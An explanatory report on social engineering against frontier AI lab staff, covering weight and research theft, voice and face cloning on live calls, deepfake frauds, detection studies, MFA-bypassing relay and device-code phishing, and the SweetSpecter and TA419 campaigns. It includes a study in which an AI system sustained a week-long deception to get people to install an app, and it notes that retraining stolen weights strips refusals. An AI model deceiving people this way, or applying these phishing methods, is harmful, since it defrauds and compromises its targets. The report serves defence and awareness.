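# Impersonation and social engineering attacks on the staff of frontier AI labs

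## What attackers want from AI labs and how deception works

Social engineering means getting access, information or action by deceiving or pressuring a person. Its most familiar form is impersonation. The attacker poses as a colleague, supplier, recruiter or official to get the victim to do something they would refuse to do for a stranger. Criminals and intelligence services have used social engineering against banks, ministries and manufacturers for decades. More recent targets include frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An attacker may want to copy a lab's model weights, extract its algorithmic insights or misdirect its decisions.

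### The three aims

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND, traced their value to the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Those models are old now, but the gap still makes theft attractive. A thief also escapes the lab's controls. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who led the RAND work, explained that a lab cannot monitor a copy running on someone else's machines, and that further training can remove the refusals the lab built in.

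Different attackers would want model weights for different reasons. Nevo estimates that a state competing for economic or military advantage might gain years of progress. A terrorist group would need the model for one harmful purpose, so it would hardly matter if the lab had a better model a few months later. Less capable attackers mostly want money, though Nevo says a surprising number do it for fun.

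Algorithmic insights are the research knowledge that makes training work or makes it cheaper, such as methods, settings and failed experiments. A second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, whereas a stolen training method is useful only to a thief with the chips, data and engineers to train models, who can then apply it to every later model. Rival developers and the states behind them therefore have the most obvious use for stolen methods, while a criminal gang could do little with them except sell them.

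A research insight can be very small compared with a model's weights, which fill terabytes. Lab researchers told the consultancy Gladstone AI, for its report *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), that a single insight could sometimes make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. Deception suits this kind of theft unusually well because an attacker who can get a researcher talking may not need to enter the lab's systems.

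The literature has much less on misdirected decisions. Both RAND studies concentrate on theft. The closest case they cover is what RAND calls an organizational leverage attack, in which an adversary makes an investment or grant that looks innocent and later uses the financial or legal hold to force access. Here the attacker fools or coerces the institution itself. Other versions are so far mostly hypothetical. An instruction forged in an executive's name might lead staff to switch off a safeguard, release a model early or pay the wrong account, and fabricated evidence about a model's safety might delay a launch. A fraudster would want the payment, a rival would want the delay, and a hostile state might want the safeguard switched off.

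### Basic terms

A pretext is an invented identity and story that make a false request seem normal. Phishing uses deceptive messages to obtain logins or get malicious software installed. Spear phishing targets a chosen person, and voice phishing is carried out over a voice call, sometimes with a cloned voice. A deepfake is audio or video made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not.

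Many of these attacks end at a login page. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code or a hardware key. It helps, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that slightly more advanced deception gets past the most common versions. One reason is that a thief who has the session token, the file that keeps a user logged in, needs no password. A phishing-resistant login uses a security key or passkey that works only on the genuine site, so an imitation page gets nothing usable from it.

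An insider is anyone with legitimate access. A deceived insider believes the request is genuine and would stop on learning the truth. A coerced insider knows what is happening but complies under threat. A malicious insider also knows, and acts willingly out of greed, grievance or conviction, either on their own initiative or after an outsider recruits them. Calling a colleague back on a known number can expose a deception, but it does not stop an insider who already understands what they are doing. Insiders can also move from one category to another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an extortion method in which the attacker persuades someone to commit a small breach that seems harmless, then reveals that it was serious, possibly criminal, and threatens to report it unless the person keeps cooperating.

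### The stages of an attack

In a social engineering attack, the attacker commonly researches the target, prepares a pretext, makes contact, makes a request, and then uses what they gained. An invented example shows how these steps fit together at a lab.

Dana is an engineer who works on making training runs cheaper. The attacker finds her name on a paper, learns which team she belongs to from a recorded talk, and sees on her social media that she has just attended a workshop. He impersonates an academic who was also there. He writes to her personal account, which the lab's mail filters don't cover, and for a week they discuss only research. Then he asks her to comment on a shared draft that requires her work login. The login page is fake and captures her session token. With it, he can read internal documents and chat, find out which colleagues can access the weights, and send the next request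 from her real account.

The early stages leave almost no trace inside the lab. The request is the first point where a rule or technical control could stop the attack, and by the last stage the attacker is using a real person's identity, which makes the next deception easier. The attacker could instead have skipped the login and just asked Dana what had worked for her team. Intelligence services call this elicitation, a seemingly innocent conversation that one party has arranged to draw out information. There would then be no suspicious login to investigate, and Dana might never realise she had anything to report.

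### Five grades of attacker

RAND grades attackers by the resources behind a single operation, using five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5. OC1 is roughly one person with some security expertise, several days and up to $1,000. OC2 is a capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000. OC3 covers criminal syndicates and industrial spies, with about ten experienced people working for months and up to $1 million. RAND also places insiders in OC3, because defending against an employee with little money but real access takes a similar investment. OC4 is routine work for a strong intelligence service, with about a hundred people, a year, up to $10 million, legal cover and the power to intercept communications. The leading cyber nations can mount more than a hundred such operations a year. OC5 covers the few operations those nations care about most, with around a thousand people,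 several years and up to $1 billion. Each grade has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to stop it.

Deception is hard to place on this scale because even attackers with the smallest budgets can attempt it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists in AI and security, who judged social engineering feasible even at OC1 because it depends on human and procedural failures by the defender. A larger budget presumably lets attackers be more patient and credible, for example by creating a cover identity that survives checking or keeping up friendly contact for months before the first request.

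### Why lab staff are exposed

Attackers can easily research people who work at AI labs. Papers name their authors and show who works with whom. Conference talks and podcasts provide long, clean recordings of a person's voice, and often their face, and reveal their vocabulary and current interests. Attackers can also reach staff through personal email and social media accounts, which are outside the lab's own defences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that researchers may also keep copies of work code, notebooks and documents on their own devices.

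Working habits in AI make a pretext easier to sustain. Researchers value openness, so a stranger's technical question can look like ordinary professional interest, and AI systems are complicated enough that there is nearly always a plausible reason to ask. Remote workers lose a chance to expose a false message by asking a colleague a quick question across a desk. The specialists in the RAND study put gathering secrets from and through people (human intelligence) at the top of their concerns, and they worried particularly about staff who let things slip in casual conversation. Their concerns are based on expert judgement, not a count of incidents.

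Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite experiments from 2016 at 46 companies in eight countries, in which testers tried to capture sensitive information just by looking around. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and 49 percent of attempts took less than fifteen minutes. The experiments did not single out AI labs, but lab staff also work in cafés, at conferences and on trains, and a valuable training method may fit on one screen.

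When labs hire quickly, they bring in people whom nobody there has known for long. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, labs recruit with little thought for national security and rely heavily on social networks that outsiders can often read. An attacker can use these networks to see whose recommendations the labs trust.

Labs also rely on contractors they did not hire themselves, and an impersonator could pose as one or try to recruit one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software call a model. They used it to run Anthropic models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, until Anthropic received an outside tip in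 April 2026 and contained the incident within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights, and the article does not mention any employee being deceived.

### Testimony about lab culture

The best-known description of security habits inside the labs comes from Gladstone AI, which interviewed insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs in coordination with the US State Department. Its founders described the results to The Washington Times (2024). Jeremie Harris, the chief executive, spoke of staff who took their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work. His brother Edouard said an insider had described a lab's security official telling a colleague that Chinese theft was no concern, because no model resembling the lab's work had appeared in China. That inference is poor, since a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

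The testimony has obvious weaknesses. The sources are anonymous, the story about the security official is third-hand, and Gladstone would not say which lab had which problem. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously, OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond, and the State Department said that the assessment did not represent the government's views. Situational Awareness' *lock down the labs*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is as harsh as the testimony. It complains that labs compared their security with that of "random tech startups" instead of defence projects.

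A year later, researchers told Gladstone that security had "improved somewhat" but would not withstand an attack by a state, and its 2025 report still called leaks "extremely common". One former OpenAI researcher described a flaw that he thought would have let any employee copy weights from the lab's servers undetected, and said it went unaddressed for months.

More recent reporting suggests that labs now take spies more seriously. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that OpenAI and other firms train staff in counterintelligence, including how to recognise honeypots (approaches that use romance or sex to obtain secrets). OpenAI and Anthropic have also been recruiting from US intelligence, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). These measures are evidence of concern, but outsiders cannot tell how much harder they have made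 the labs to deceive. Either way, the café laptops of 2024 are a poor guide to security at the labs in late 2026.

### How thin the public record is

Only a few attempts on labs have become public. OpenAI disclosed in 2024 that a group known as SweetSpecter had sent phishing emails to its staff. Another group, TA419, posed as an Anthropic employee, but its targets were AI policy experts outside the labs (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). In October 2026 the FBI announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive conference room with a $14 circuit board plugged into the back of a television (Leavy, 2026, *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage*). The case may be the first confirmed spying inside an AI firm, according to *Espionage Comes For AI* (Bhutia, 2026), though the charge against the engineer is still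 an allegation.

Two capable models have leaked, but neither leak is strong evidence about labs that guard their models. Meta was giving its first Llama model to almost anyone who asked when someone posted it online in 2023. Mistral, a French developer, had shared its Miqu model fairly openly with clients, and an employee of one client uploaded it in 2024. Neither leak was the kind of theft that worried Nevo.

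Labs have reasons to keep quiet about worse incidents, since disclosure can alarm customers and show other attackers what works. Gladstone heard of a successful attack on the AI data centre of a leading US technology company, in which intellectual property was stolen. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* repeats the story without naming the company or the method. Victims may also not know they have been attacked. RAND found that most advanced groups that establish themselves in a network stay there undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, hackers attributed to Russian intelligence had about 14 months of undetected access to organisations that included Microsoft and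 several US government departments.

A lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that the labs are safe, but it is no evidence that they have been robbed. A former defence official told Gladstone that the Chinese state had almost certainly penetrated all of the labs severely, and Gladstone advises readers to assume that Beijing already knows every algorithmic secret the US labs hold. That assumption may be prudent for planning, but the official gave no example that others could check. Experts disagree widely about what the strongest states can do. Some told Nevo's team that standard industry practice would keep these states out, while others said that nothing physically possible would. Nevo thought that known breaches ruled out the first view and that the second went slightly too far, since states are known to have wanted some secrets and failed to get them.

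## Cloned voices and faces on live calls

AI researchers' talks and podcasts contain far more speech than an impostor needs to sound like them on a call. The best-known frauds of this kind targeted an engineering firm, an advertising group, a carmaker, and several hospitals and finance companies. The attackers were after money, and none of the identified targets is an AI lab. This section therefore infers what a fake call could do at a lab from other companies' experience and from experiments on how people judge voices and faces.

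### Copying a voice

Developers train a voice-cloning system on recordings of many speakers to teach it how speech sounds in general and how voices differ. The developers of one system, NaturalSpeech 2, used 44,000 hours of audio, according to *When voices can be cloned*. Once trained, the system needs only a short recording of the target to imitate that person's voice. Typically the software converts the recording into a list of numbers that represents the character of the voice, then generates new speech to match.

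Cloning a voice no longer takes expertise or much money. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with the commercial service ElevenLabs, using only each person's responses to two prompts. Instant cloning on that service cost as little as $5 a month.

Once an attacker has cloned a voice, they can produce speech in two ways. In text-to-speech, someone types the words, or a language model writes them, and the software reads them out in the target's voice. In voice conversion, the attacker talks into a microphone and the software changes the voice while keeping the words. According to *Expose Your Disguise* (2026), the software turns the attacker's speech into an internal representation, maps it onto the target's voice, and reconstructs sound from the result. The conversion preserves the attacker's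 pauses, emphasis and emotion, so the output sounds like a person in conversation. Current systems convert speech in under a tenth of a second.

*Expose Your Disguise* also calls text-to-speech unsuitable for live fraud, because speech generated from raw text loses those nuances. That seems too strong. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) cites ViKing, a system that joined a language model to speech synthesis and a telephone line, and extracted sensitive information from people in controlled experiments. *SENTRY* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a larger study by Heiding and colleagues in which AI-generated voices got more than 36 percent of people to comply in emotionally charged scenarios. Automated calls suit an attacker who wants to try hundreds of people. For a single call to a lab engineer, voice conversion is probably better, since a human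 impostor who knows the field can improvise when the engineer asks a technical question.

### Swapping a face

Live face-swapping software processes video one frame at a time. It finds the attacker's face in the webcam image and measures its position and expression. It then generates the impersonated person's face with the same position and expression, and blends it into the frame to match the skin tone and lighting. At 30 frames a second, it has about 33 milliseconds per frame. The hair, neck, shoulders and room usually remain the attacker's own, so the swap is more convincing if the attacker looks a little like the person being impersonated.

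An attacker can also animate a still photograph, or alter the lips in genuine footage of the target to match new words. Prepared footage can look better than a live swap because its maker can spend more time on it and discard failed attempts, but the attacker cannot use it to answer questions during the call.

### What a live call does to the fake

Voice conversion adds too little delay for most people to notice. Swapping a face generally takes longer than converting a voice, so the lips lag behind the voice unless the attacker delays the sound to match, which makes every reply late. An automated caller has to detect that the other person has finished, compose an answer and start speaking, which can leave unnatural gaps. A caller can blame a bad connection for any of these problems.

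A person using voice conversion can handle interruptions easily, because they hear them and stop talking. An automated caller may talk over the other person or lose track of what was being said. Prepared footage keeps playing whatever anyone says, so whoever runs the meeting has to make sure nobody expects a conversation.

The edge of a faked face may shimmer or slip when a lamp is switched on to one side, a hand crosses the mouth or the head turns to profile, because the software has to fill in missing detail. Some people therefore ask a caller they suspect to turn their head. Visible distortion is good evidence of a fake, but a lack of distortion doesn't prove the caller is real, because the attacker may have better software.

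Phone and conferencing systems distort genuine voices too. *Defense Against Synthetic Speech* (2026) lists narrowed bandwidth, automatic volume adjustment, echo cancellation and the filling in of lost data as causes. A real colleague on a poor line can sound artificial, and the same processing can hide flaws in a cloned voice.

### Four frauds

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message in the name of the company's chief financial officer about a confidential transaction. Hong Kong police said the employee was suspicious at first. The employee stopped doubting it after joining a video conference with what looked like the finance chief and several other colleagues, all of them fake. The employee then made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million (roughly US$25 million) and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

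*Expose Your Disguise* attributes the call to real-time voice conversion, but the police said at the time that the fraudsters had prepared the video from public footage of the executives and barely interacted with the employee beyond asking for a self-introduction. The police account deserves more weight, since they investigated the case and the paper mentions it only in passing. If the police were right, the most famous deepfake call did not need live technology, because the employee was a subordinate who expected to listen.

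**WPP.** Fraudsters tried and failed to deceive the head of an agency owned by the advertising group WPP, the Guardian reported in May 2024. They opened a WhatsApp account with a public photograph of WPP's chief executive, Mark Read, and used it to set up a Microsoft Teams meeting with the agency head. In the meeting they played YouTube footage of another senior executive with a cloned voice, while someone posing as Read stayed off camera and typed in the chat window. They asked the agency head to set up a new business, aiming to get money and personal details. Read credited the vigilance of his staff, including the executive concerned, for stopping the attempt.

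**Ferrari.** In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages from someone posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, on an unfamiliar number. The sender mentioned a secret acquisition and told the executive to be ready to sign a confidentiality agreement. The executive then received a phone call in a voice that reproduced Vigna's southern Italian accent. According to Bloomberg, the executive noticed slightly mechanical intonation and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up. Such a question tests what the caller knows, so it works however good the voice is, but it would fail against someone who had read the two men's messages.

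**The New York indictment.** In the largest case, which is still an allegation, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed charges in November 2026 against three men over a scheme that allegedly took more than $129 million from companies around the world. The men were arrested in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September, and extradition requests are pending, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the department's phrase for what news reports call AI.

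ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) describes the alleged scheme. An employee, often in accounting, received an email in the chief executive's name asking for help with a confidential transaction. In a phone or video call that followed, AI imitated the executive's voice and sometimes image. The "executive" referred the employee to a supposed lawyer at a major firm, another impostor, who gave the payment instructions. One defendant, Jacob Soall, allegedly played British lawyers using a handwritten script. He also persuaded employees not to discuss the deal with colleagues, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israelis charged in international AI fraud, money laundering scheme*.

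ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs, defrauding companies* (2026) dates the scheme from July 2024 to February 2026 and gives the losses of six victims. The losses range from about $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. They total $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total, and average more than $5 million. If the other victims lost similar amounts, about two dozen companies paid. The indictment alleges that the group targeted thousands, so perhaps one attempt in a hundred worked, or fewer, but even that rate would be lucrative with losses this large.

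*Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) describes an attempted fraud against a New York investment firm in October 2024. An employee authorised a transfer of $2.85 million, but the firm's operations department blocked it.

### How well people spot fakes

Across studies, people detect deepfakes little better than they would by guessing. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an overall accuracy of 55.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 48.9 to 62.1. That interval includes 50 percent, the accuracy expected from guessing, so the result does not rule out that people were guessing. Accuracy was 57.3 percent for video and 62.1 percent for audio. The audio figure comes from only eight results and its interval runs from 38 to 83 percent, so it is a poor guide to any particular kind of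 recording.

The average also mixes clumsy fakes with good ones. *Is this real?* cites studies of deepfake video in which accuracy ranged from 58 to 89 percent.

The experiments by Barrington and colleagues are more useful for understanding impersonation by phone. In one, 304 of the 604 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both, without being told that some voices were AI-generated. When one clip was a real speaker and the other was that speaker's clone, listeners judged them to be the same person about 80 percent of the time. When the clips came from two different people with similar voices, the typical listener answered "same" for only 11 percent of pairs, so listeners were not just giving that answer every time.

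The other 300 listeners heard single clips and had to decide whether each was real or AI. Even though they were listening for fakes, they recognised only 60.8 percent of the clones and correctly accepted 67.4 percent of the real voices. An employee who used the same judgement at work would wrongly suspect many genuine colleagues.

It is hard to know how well these results carry over to a lab. The listeners did not know the speakers, but someone who has worked with a person for years can draw on shared memories and knows how they talk. The listeners were also concentrating on the voice, while an employee on a call is mostly thinking about the request. The clips averaged about five seconds, much shorter than most calls.

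Clones seemed easier to detect in longer, unscripted speech. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 56.7 percent for scripted clips and 76.7 percent for unscripted ones. Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. But their clones were text-to-speech readings of transcripts, whereas an attacker using voice conversion speaks spontaneously, with real hesitations. Open-ended questions are still worth asking because they may expose a caller who doesn't know the subject.

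Newer studies also find that people often mistake AI voices for human ones, but they don't establish how often. Bhatti and colleagues played 16 short scam-call clips, half of them AI, to 22 people, who got 37.5 percent right. Most listeners took three quarters of the AI clips for human and most of the human clips for AI, often with some confidence. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, which the researchers had put into both kinds of clip. The exact score means little because the study had so few listeners and only four voices. The AI voices were also generic, not copies of people the listeners might recognise. In the study by Heiding and colleagues, people identified AI callers about 70 percent of the time, and frequent users of AI tools did no better than people who had never used them. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reports that listeners lean towards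 calling cloned voices human.

Training might help a little. When Diel and colleagues pooled experiments with aids such as feedback training or AI support, accuracy rose to 65.1 percent. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, found 62.2 percent accuracy in similar experiments on faces. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief listening practice changed people's brain responses to fake speech but did not make their answers more accurate. A lab that trained its staff to listen for fakes could expect them to still miss a large share.

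### Detection software outside the laboratory

Detectors often score close to perfect on the data sets that researchers build to test them. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had actually come across, collected from social media and a public fact-checking service. Its main measure was AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random genuine item, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC of open-source detectors was 50 percent lower on video and 48 percent lower on audio than in older tests, which left many of them at the level of guessing. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts.

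Some of that drop reflects the choice of material, because people tended to submit items they could not judge for themselves. The audio results may overstate the accuracy of the commercial detectors, because when the team could not trace a recording's origin, they labelled it fake only if it had audible flaws and at least two of those detectors agreed.

*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) shows how much a detector's catch rate depends on the tolerance for false alarms. Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind and tested the company's own detector. On the Deepfake-Eval-2024 videos, it reached an AUC of 0.82, slightly above the 0.79 of the best commercial system in the earlier study. When they set it to flag no more than 1 percent of genuine videos, it caught 24 percent of the fakes, a weakness the company had little reason to exaggerate.

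*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 detectors on recorded face swaps. On a standard benchmark, the people averaged 74.3 percent accuracy and the detectors 61.0 percent. On videos that volunteers had filmed at home on their own devices, the people scored 78.4 percent and the detectors 53.7 percent. People mostly erred by accepting fakes, while detectors mostly erred by rejecting genuine videos. Combining several people's ratings of the same home video raised accuracy to 92.8 percent. Staff on a group call could in principle compare their judgments in a similar way, but an impostor who insists on secrecy prevents this.

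These were recordings, and most work calls have better lighting and show the face from the front. The results are still a reason not to use such detectors on calls, because staff who work from home also have uneven lighting and cheap cameras.

A detector for live calls also has to decide within seconds. Banerjee and colleagues designed SENTRY to do this inside a phone network with little computing power. It correctly classified 98.75 percent of clips in a set of high-quality audio and 94.75 percent in another set that they ran through a simulated phone line. Phone lines remove the high frequencies where synthetic speech often differs from real speech. But the researchers have tested SENTRY only on voice generators that also appeared in its training data, and they cite earlier work in which detectors' error rates rose as much as tenfold on recordings found online. An attacker targeting a particular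 lab can choose a new generator, or try several against commercial detectors before calling.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a detector that kept its accuracy on live calls would raise mostly false alarms, because fake calls are rare. Suppose that 1 call in 10,000 is fake, and that a detector catches 95 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine calls. Out of a million calls, 100 are fake, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 genuine calls. Only about one in 527 alarms is correct, so staff would soon learn to ignore them.

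Raising the threshold for an alarm doesn't solve the problem if the detector then misses most fakes. At the setting that Miyachi and Uys reported for video, the same million calls would produce 24 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so still only about 0.24 percent of alarms would be correct. The detector would miss the other 76 fakes.

Restricting the detector to risky calls helps more. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and fakes should be much more common among unexpected calls that ask for money, access or secrets. If 1 in 100 of those calls were fake, a detector that catches 95 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of real calls would be right in about 16 percent of its alarms, which could justify a second check. But a lab that can identify these calls could require a second check on all of them, such as calling back on a known number or asking for an agreed code word.

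### Do impostors need deepfakes?

Impostors were stealing from companies by email long before voice cloning was cheap, and sceptics argue that most still succeed without it. The four cases partly support this view. Each began with a written message about a confidential deal or new venture that seemed to come from the company's leadership. Prosecutors in New York allege that the group used AI faces only in some cases. The employee at the investment firm authorised $2.85 million after a message from a false chief executive and a referral to a false lawyer, and Edelson's account of that attempt mentions no cloned voice. An impostor posing as a lawyer the employee has never met does not need to imitate a particular voice, although prosecutors allege that the group also used AI to imitate lawyers.

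The Arup case is the best evidence for the opposing view. The employee doubted the written message and might well have stopped there, but the video meeting made it believable. This suggests deepfakes matter most when a target hesitates and looks for confirmation, which asking to speak to the sender used to be a reasonable way to get.

Publicised cases cannot show how often impostors use deepfakes. Journalists are more likely to report a fraud with a cloned executive than one with an ordinary email, which makes deepfakes look more common than they are. But someone who took a phone call usually has no recording of it, so investigators may never learn that a voice was synthetic. The sceptics are probably right about most impersonation. Their argument is less reassuring for a lab, where an attacker may spend months deceiving one person and can add a cloned voice for very little money.

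The request would probably be different at a lab too. A caller using a research director's cloned voice could ask an engineer why a training run had failed or which method had fixed it. The investment firm could block its transfer because the payment had to pass through another department, but the engineer's answer would go straight to the caller.

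## False identities in email and messages

The frauds at Arup and Ferrari began with a written message, as did the two best-known cases involving AI labs. In 2024, SweetSpecter wrote to OpenAI's staff and tried to install spyware. In 2026, TA419 used Anthropic's name to try to get logins from policy experts outside the labs, and neither group asked for money.

### Building a pretext over several messages

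An email from a stranger that asks for a password looks suspicious because nothing has led up to the request. For this reason, the impostor in the example of Dana, the engineer, discussed only research for a week before asking for anything that needed her login. A reply to a harmless first message confirms that the address works and that the target accepts the story, and any later link or file arrives in a conversation the target has already joined. Mail filters are also less likely to catch the first message because it contains no link or attachment. The final request can be for something other than a login. Attackers used a fake meeting to deceive a maintainer of Axios, a widely used software library.

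This approach takes a lot of labour. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside romance-baiting operations, in which fraudsters befriend victims for weeks before steering them into fake investments. In one Myanmar operation with about 300 staff, 87 percent worked only on finding victims and winning their trust.

The researchers then tested whether AI could do that work. For a week, 22 volunteers texted with two partners they believed were human, but one was an AI system. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About 46 percent did so for the AI and 18 percent for the human, or roughly ten people compared with four. Some volunteers briefly suspected the AI, but nearly all of them accepted its excuses.

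The gap between the two partners is less reliable than the finding that an AI could keep up the deception for a week. The sample was small, the two partners recommended different apps, and the humans were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced fraudsters. The volunteers had also agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a lab researcher can ignore a stranger. Still, an attacker who can automate friendly correspondence could pursue many researchers at once, for months if necessary.

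### How a relay page defeats ordinary MFA

A simple fake login page collects only a password, while a relay page also collects the second proof that MFA requires. The relay page sits between the victim and the real site and passes information in each direction. Security companies call this method adversary-in-the-middle phishing.

If an engineer opens such a page and types her password, the attacker's server enters it on the real site, which prompts for a code from her phone. The attacker's server shows her the same prompt, she types the code, and the server submits it before it expires. The real site accepts the login and sends a session token to the attacker's server, because that server submitted the login. The engineer may then see the document she expected and not notice the attack.

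A login code shows that an engineer has her phone, but not that she is typing the code into the real site. A security key addresses this because it works only with the site where it was registered. Without one, an attacker who steals a session token through a fake login page can use the account for as long as the token remains valid, and changing the password may not end the session.

In device-code phishing, the attacker starts a login on their own device, receives a short code from the service, and persuades the victim to enter it on the service's real login page. When the victim approves the request, the service sends the attacker a token for the victim's account.

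TechRadar's *Hackers use fake OpenAI, SpaceX, and Anthropic event invites* describes criminals using both methods in late 2026. They built websites for fake events, including an OpenAI livestream and an Anthropic presentation, and offered rewards such as a free ChatGPT subscription to anyone who logged in with a Microsoft or Google account. Push Security, the company that found the campaign, did not know how the links reached people. Nothing in the report suggests that the criminals targeted lab staff. They used the labs' names because employees everywhere want access to new AI tools.

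### SweetSpecter's emails to OpenAI staff

In May 2024 SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group, emailed a small number of OpenAI employees, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), each email had an attachment that, when opened, would have shown a list of apparent ChatGPT error messages while installing malware in the background. The malware would have let the group run commands on the computer, take screenshots and copy files. The pretext was well chosen because staff at a software company expect complaints about the product and have a reason to open a list of errors.

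OpenAI learned of the campaign from what it called a credible source, whose security team had seen the group emailing OpenAI employees' corporate and personal accounts. OpenAI's security team then contacted the employees it believed the group had targeted and found that existing controls had kept the emails out of their corporate inboxes.

It is less clear what happened to the emails sent to personal accounts. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) calls the attempts on both kinds of account unsuccessful, but the only controls it describes protected corporate mail. The case is good evidence for filtering and for sharing warnings between companies, but it provides almost no evidence of how well OpenAI's staff recognise a false identity, because the filter stopped the emails before they reached work inboxes.

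The security company Proofpoint was following the group before it began targeting people in AI. Since November 2023, Proofpoint had seen only a handful of campaigns using the same malicious software, against a US telecommunications company, an international media organisation and a South Asian government organisation. The May 2024 campaign had fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected to one leading US AI organisation, which Proofpoint did not name. Almost all the email addresses the group targeted across its campaigns seemed to be public.

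The group sent the May emails from a free account, and its software was a variant of an older program that Chinese-speaking hackers commonly use. It seems to have put its effort into choosing whom to write to rather than into its tools. Proofpoint thought the group was probably trying to obtain non-public information about generative AI, partly because the sender wanted an introduction to "technical personnel".

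The evidence about who was behind the emails is weaker. Traces of Chinese in the software suggest that the operators spoke Chinese, but Proofpoint could not tie the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence. It noted that Reuters had reported on 8 May 2024 that the US government was working to limit Chinese access to generative AI. But Proofpoint first observed most of the campaign's files that same day, so the group had probably started preparing before the story appeared. Fiegerman (2024) reported in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* that China has repeatedly denied US allegations of cyberattacks.

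While investigating the emails, OpenAI found that the group was also using ChatGPT, and banned accounts that shared the campaign's infrastructure. The users had asked about software vulnerabilities, topics that would interest government employees, and attachment names that filters would not block. They had also asked for new versions of a job recruitment message. OpenAI concluded that the group could have got everything ChatGPT gave it from public sources.

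### TA419 and the borrowed name of Anthropic

In February 2026, an AI policy analyst at a US think tank received an email that appeared to come from a senior Anthropic employee. The sender asked for feedback on the US military's use of Anthropic's AI model, Claude, which was then in public dispute. The email was sent by TA419, a group that Proofpoint describes as aligned with China. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) made the group's activities public that autumn.

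A second round of emails began on 8 July. TA419 first posed as Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and then as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist who used to work at the State Department. It invited experts to join an AI policy committee that did not exist, or to contribute to a Senate report on export controls and supply chains.

Markovic (2026) reported in *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* that these first emails contained no malicious links. TA419 sent a link only to people who replied. The link led through other sites to what looked like a shared folder of documents on OneDrive, Microsoft's file-storage service. Anyone who tried to open a document saw a fake Microsoft login window, which relayed the password and MFA code to Microsoft and was designed to capture the resulting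 session token. The group's software also selected the option to stay signed in, presumably to make the stolen session last longer.

Stan reports that the campaign had fewer than ten targets and that Reuters identified one of them as Alex Engler, a former White House official who now runs a research centre. Otto (2026), in *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation*, notes that Proofpoint did not say whether TA419 got into any accounts. Proofpoint connected TA419 to China through the group's software, servers and choice of targets, but did not directly link the campaign to the Chinese government.

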